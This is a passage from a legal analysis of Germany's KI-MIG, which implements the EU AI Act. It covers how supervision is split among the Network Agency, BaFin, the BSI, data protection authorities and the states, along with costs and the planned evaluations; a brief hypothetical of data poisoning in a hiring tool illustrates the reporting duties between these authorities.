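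The chamber probably qualifies if Article 74(8) only requires freedom from instructions. If the other conditions also apply, the lack of a separate budget is the hardest defect to justify, because the directive expressly requires one and the government's defence does not mention it. The lack of a requirement for data protection experience is also a problem, but the government could solve it by appointing people who have that experience. The Bundestag could have corrected both defects with a few lines, but it left the provisions on the chamber unchanged.

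### What the data protection authorities received

Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, was one of the ten experts at the March hearing. The heads of the Network Agency and the BSI also took part, but nobody from BaFin did. Specht-Riemenschneider asked for binding guidance from the data protection authorities on data protection questions, and for their mandatory involvement in difficult cases. This was less than the DSK had wanted in October 2025, when it was still demanding that its members supervise police AI.

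Her request drew on a July 2023 judgment of the European Court of Justice, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Meta, Facebook's parent company, from combining users' data from different services and websites without their consent. The authority considered the practice an abuse of market power, partly because, in its view, it breached the GDPR. Meta objected that a competition authority was not entitled to apply data protection law.

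The court allowed the competition authority to examine compliance with the GDPR where its own case required it, but attached conditions. The authority must first check whether a data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it must follow that ruling, but it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it has doubts, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision. The data protection authority must respond within a reasonable time. If it doesn't, the competition authority can continue alone.

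Market surveillance authorities can face the same problem, because whether an AI system endangers fundamental rights may depend on whether its developer was allowed to use people's data for training. The court based its conditions on the general duty of authorities to cooperate sincerely under EU law, so those conditions very likely apply here too, whatever the KI-MIG provides. The judgment therefore strongly supports mandatory involvement in difficult cases. It gives less support to binding guidance, because it binds other authorities only to existing decisions about particular conduct.

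The KI-MIG grants part of the request. Under section 9(4), market surveillance authorities must involve the federal and state data protection authorities whenever a case touches their area of responsibility, not only in difficult cases. But the section does not specify when or how to involve them, and it does not require the market surveillance authority to follow their answer. It gives the Bundeskartellamt the same rights.

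The Greens tried to close this gap with a motion to require the data protection authorities to issue and update binding guidelines for assessing risks. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted it down. The government nevertheless expects much of the same work to happen voluntarily. Its cost estimate includes 4.6 additional posts for the Federal Commissioner, at about €1 million a year, to develop joint guidance and discuss complex cases with the Network Agency. If the two authorities disagree about the GDPR, however, only the case law obliges the agency to defer to the Commissioner.

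Section 13(2) goes further, but only for the regulatory sandbox that the Network Agency must run. Article 59 of the AI Act allows developers in a sandbox to reuse personal data that others collected for a different purpose, if they are building certain systems in the public interest, such as systems that detect diseases. The competent data protection authority, not the Network Agency, assesses whether a project meets the data protection conditions for reusing the data.

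## The law in force since July 2026: the BSI's interim role and the state authorities

The KI-MIG gives the BSI two tasks. The BSI authorises the testing bodies that certify biometric AI, and it tells the AI supervisors when it suspects that a high-risk system is poorly protected against attacks. It holds both tasks only as a stand-in. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt assigns them to Germany's market surveillance authority under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's regulation on the security of hardware and software, but Germany had not yet named that authority in July 2026.

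The Bundestag has since chosen the BSI, passing the necessary act on 15 October 2026, as Löw (2026) reported in *CRA-Gesetz*. When the act takes effect, the interim period ends and the BSI keeps both AI tasks permanently, with no need to amend the KI-MIG. The Bundesrat must first let the act pass, but it has little reason to delay it, since it raised no objections to the bill in June (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates*, 2026).

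### The BSI as notifying authority

The BSI authorises testing bodies only for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III. For AI in products such as medical devices, the existing notifying authorities for those products authorise the testing bodies. The KI-MIG names no notifying authority for the other seven areas of Annex III. The Bundesrat suspected that this was a gap, but the government replied that no such authority is needed because providers in those areas can assess their own systems. They may still pay for a voluntary assessment, but the assessor needs no authorisation.

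Suppose a company develops face recognition that stadium operators can use to spot people banned from matches. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the company may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the harmonised technical standards. Otherwise it needs a certificate, and several organisations have to act before it can get one:

1. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, assesses whether a testing body is competent to examine biometric AI. It also monitors the testing body afterwards.
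2. The BSI authorises the testing body and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which can object. The BSI can attach conditions, set a time limit or reserve the right to withdraw the authorisation.
3. The testing body examines the face recognition system and issues the certificate.

The BSI never examines the system itself. Once it is on sale, the Network Agency supervises it.

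On a strict reading of the KI-MIG, the BSI cannot fine testing bodies until the Cyber Resilience Act legislation is in force. A testing body that withholds required information from the notifying authority risks a fine of up to €50,000. Section 17 lists the authorities that can impose such fines, including the permanent notifying authority for biometric AI, but it does not mention the BSI in its interim role.

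### A hiring tool with poisoned training data

Section 10 covers the security of all high-risk AI systems, not just biometric ones. For example, a company might sell retail chains a tool that ranks job applicants. A researcher might then tell the BSI that someone has slipped thousands of fake CVs into the training data so that the tool prefers applicants who use a particular phrase. This is data poisoning, which Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against.

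The BSI cannot order the company to do anything under the AI Act. It reports its suspicion to the Network Agency, which supervises hiring tools and decides whether to act. The agency can demand the training data, bring in specialists to look for the fake CVs, and order the company to fix the tool or take it off the market. Because the case also concerns applicants' personal data, the agency has to involve the competent data protection authority. The agency then tells the BSI the result. The KI-MIG sets no deadline for these steps and gives the BSI no way to challenge a decision not to act.

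The BSI's new role under the Cyber Resilience Act changes little for high-risk AI systems. According to Löw, the BSI will be able to test digital products, demand improvements and have unsafe ones taken off the market, but Article 52 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves this work to the AI Act supervisors when the product is a high-risk AI system. In any case, Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027, and most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027.

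The BSI would report a poisoned credit-scoring model to BaFin. If a state education ministry had built its own hiring tool to select teachers, the report would go to the authority that state had chosen.

### Two sets of test criteria

The Network Agency and the BSI have to draw up joint criteria for checking the security of high-risk systems. These do not apply to financial firms. BaFin writes its own criteria for the systems it supervises, but needs the agreement of both the Network Agency and the BSI. This is probably because financial firms already have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a separate EU law on IT security that BaFin enforces. With its own criteria, BaFin can avoid testing a bank's credit-scoring model twice against different standards.

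The two sets of criteria leave a gap. Whether the joint criteria apply depends on the type of firm, while BaFin's criteria apply only to systems directly connected with a financial activity. If a bank uses the hiring tool, the Network Agency supervises it. But on the wording of section 10, the agency can't use the joint criteria because the user is a bank, and BaFin's criteria don't cover hiring. This is probably an oversight. The bank's tool still has to meet the security requirements, and the agency is free to apply similar tests.

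### AI in state police forces, schools and offices

Under section 2(6), each state decides who supervises AI systems that its own public bodies, including municipalities, sell, put into service or use. This applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The government gave the states this responsibility because it now had "considerable" constitutional doubts about federal supervision of state bodies. The data protection authorities had argued much the same.

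How freely a state can choose its supervisory authority depends on the field. For AI used in policing, border control, courts and elections, Article 74(8) of the AI Act still requires a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. For AI used in schools, universities and building offices, a state can choose almost any authority that can act impartially and has the necessary expertise. It could name its data protection commissioner for every field, or only for the police and courts. The data protection authorities can therefore still gain the role at state level that they lost at federal level, but they have to persuade each state separately.

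The KI-MIG also leaves the states in charge of AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. Deutsche Welle, the federal international broadcaster, is an exception and has its own supervisory rules.

People can complain to the Network Agency without knowing which authority their state has chosen. If a parent complains about software that grades essays at a state school, for example, the agency forwards the complaint to the responsible authority and tells the parent which authority that is. The agency must also publish contact details for all AI supervisors, including those of the states, on its website.

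### What the states wanted instead

The Bundesrat, which represents the states, had instead called for central supervision in the opinion that the Bundesregierung published with its reply. It pointed out that the federal and state governments had agreed in December 2025 to pool administrative tasks and had named the AI Act as a suitable case. It expected separate state authorities to interpret the same rules differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for scarce specialists. For police software, it warned that delays could endanger public security.

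| Bundesrat's request | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Allow states to transfer supervision to a federal authority by treaty | Still under examination |
| If one state develops tax software for the others, let its supervisor decide for all of them | Still under examination |
| Study a binding rule under which one authority checks a system for all | Rejected, because the constitution does not allow a federal agency to decide for a state authority |
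| Delay the states' responsibility by 12 months | Rejected, because the Network Agency would have to supervise state bodies in the meantime |
| Make the federation pay the states' costs | Rejected, because under the Basic Law each level of government pays for its own tasks |

The KI-MIG includes none of these requests. Tax software is the best example of what the states feared. The states develop much of it jointly, with one state programming for all. If the software contains AI, up to 16 supervisors can now examine the same program and reach different conclusions. The Bundesrat proposed a solution that already exists in data protection law, where one authority's assessment of such software can cover the other states. The government did not explain its objection to this proposal.

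Its answer on the transition year is more convincing. Without section 2(6), the Network Agency would have supervised state police and schools for a year under the default rule, despite the constitutional doubts. The Digital Omnibus has since given the states more time than they requested for the most demanding part of the work, because the duties for high-risk uses begin 16 months after the KI-MIG took effect.

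The postponement does not cover the prohibitions, so each state needs an authority that can enforce them now. For example, the AI Act bans schools from using AI to read pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A slow authority can also approve a test unintentionally. If a state university submits a plan to test a high-risk exam-marking system under real conditions and gets no response within 30 days, the test counts as approved under the KI-MIG.

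### The federal-state committee

The Network Agency runs a coordination and competence centre that gives other supervisors expert advice on request. The Bundestag expanded the centre's tasks to include training and recommendations for inspections, which partly meets the states' request for help. It also added a federal-state AI committee, in which the Network Agency, BaFin, the product authorities, the state supervisors and the Cyber Resilience Act authority can coordinate their work.

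The centre may set up this committee but does not have to, and the KI-MIG does not give the committee power to make binding decisions. If three state supervisors disagree about the same police software, the committee can discuss the case, but each supervisor still decides for itself. The data protection authorities do not have seats of their own, so a state's data protection commissioner is among the members the KI-MIG describes only if the state has chosen that commissioner as its AI supervisor.

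State bodies can also ask the Network Agency whether a program counts as AI or as high-risk. The agency may advise them only if the responsible state ministry has signed an agreement to cover the costs and staff. This advice could be useful for a small state, but it is meant for users of AI and does not replace a supervisor.

### Costs and staff

According to the government's bill of March 2026, the states and municipalities would bear about two thirds of the estimated cost of €49 million a year. The table combines the bill's figures with the government's separate estimate for BaFin.

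| Body | Additional posts | Cost per year | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Agency | 43 | €12.5 million, about half of it for IT, the regulatory sandbox and similar running costs | €3 million |
| BaFin | Just under 20, calculated from the working hours | €2.1 million, paid by the supervised firms | About €160,000 |
| BSI | 13 | €2.5 million | None given |
| ZITiS, which develops technology for the federal security authorities | 8 | €1.5 million | €850,000 |
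| BfDI | 4.6 | €1 million | None given |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which passes warnings about AI systems to the European Commission | 5 | €1 million from 2027 | None given |
| States and municipalities | No figure | €33.1 million | €28,000 |

The federal figures add up to more than €15.9 million, the federal share of the total stated in the bill, because the bill calculates budget costs and administrative effort separately.

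The estimated one-off cost for the states is hard to believe. It works out at €1,750 per state, including its municipalities, although the states may have to set up new authorities, hire staff and buy IT. The Bundesrat complained that the states could not produce reliable estimates in the time available. The government answered that the states it surveyed accounted for 76.5% of all state market surveillance, and that it had no concrete reason to doubt the result.

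That percentage is of little use for judging the new task. The surveyed states have experience checking products such as machines and toys, but not how police forces and schools use AI. Part of the survey also took place in October 2025, when the digital ministry's draft still gave that work to the Network Agency. The Bundesrat asked for separate figures for products, public bodies and media, but the government saw no need to change its estimate.

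AI supervision is a small addition to the BSI's much larger job. According to heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the government planned 95 additional BSI posts in 2026 for work on that regulation, rising to 141 by 2029. The 13 separate posts for the AI Act have to cover the testing bodies, the security of high-risk systems, and contributions to European standards and guidelines.

### The evaluations in 2028 and 2029

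The government must evaluate the division of tasks twice and report to the Bundestag each time. The first evaluation, due by the end of January 2028, covers how the authorities have carried out their tasks and worked together. The second, due by the end of July 2029, covers whether the structure is effective, encourages innovation and keeps bureaucracy low. The government must consider the views of companies, consumer groups, trade unions and civil society, and ask the authorities whether they have enough money and staff.

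Both evaluations must involve the data protection authorities, the Cyber Resilience Act authority and the Bundeskartellamt. Section 19 does not list the protection of fundamental rights among the points to examine, although this was the main concern of those who wanted the data protection authorities to supervise police AI. The government could consider it under "effective" but does not have to.

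By July 2029, the supervisors will have about 20 months of experience with high-risk uses under Annex III. Their experience with public bodies may still be limited, because older systems that these bodies use have until August 2030 to comply.
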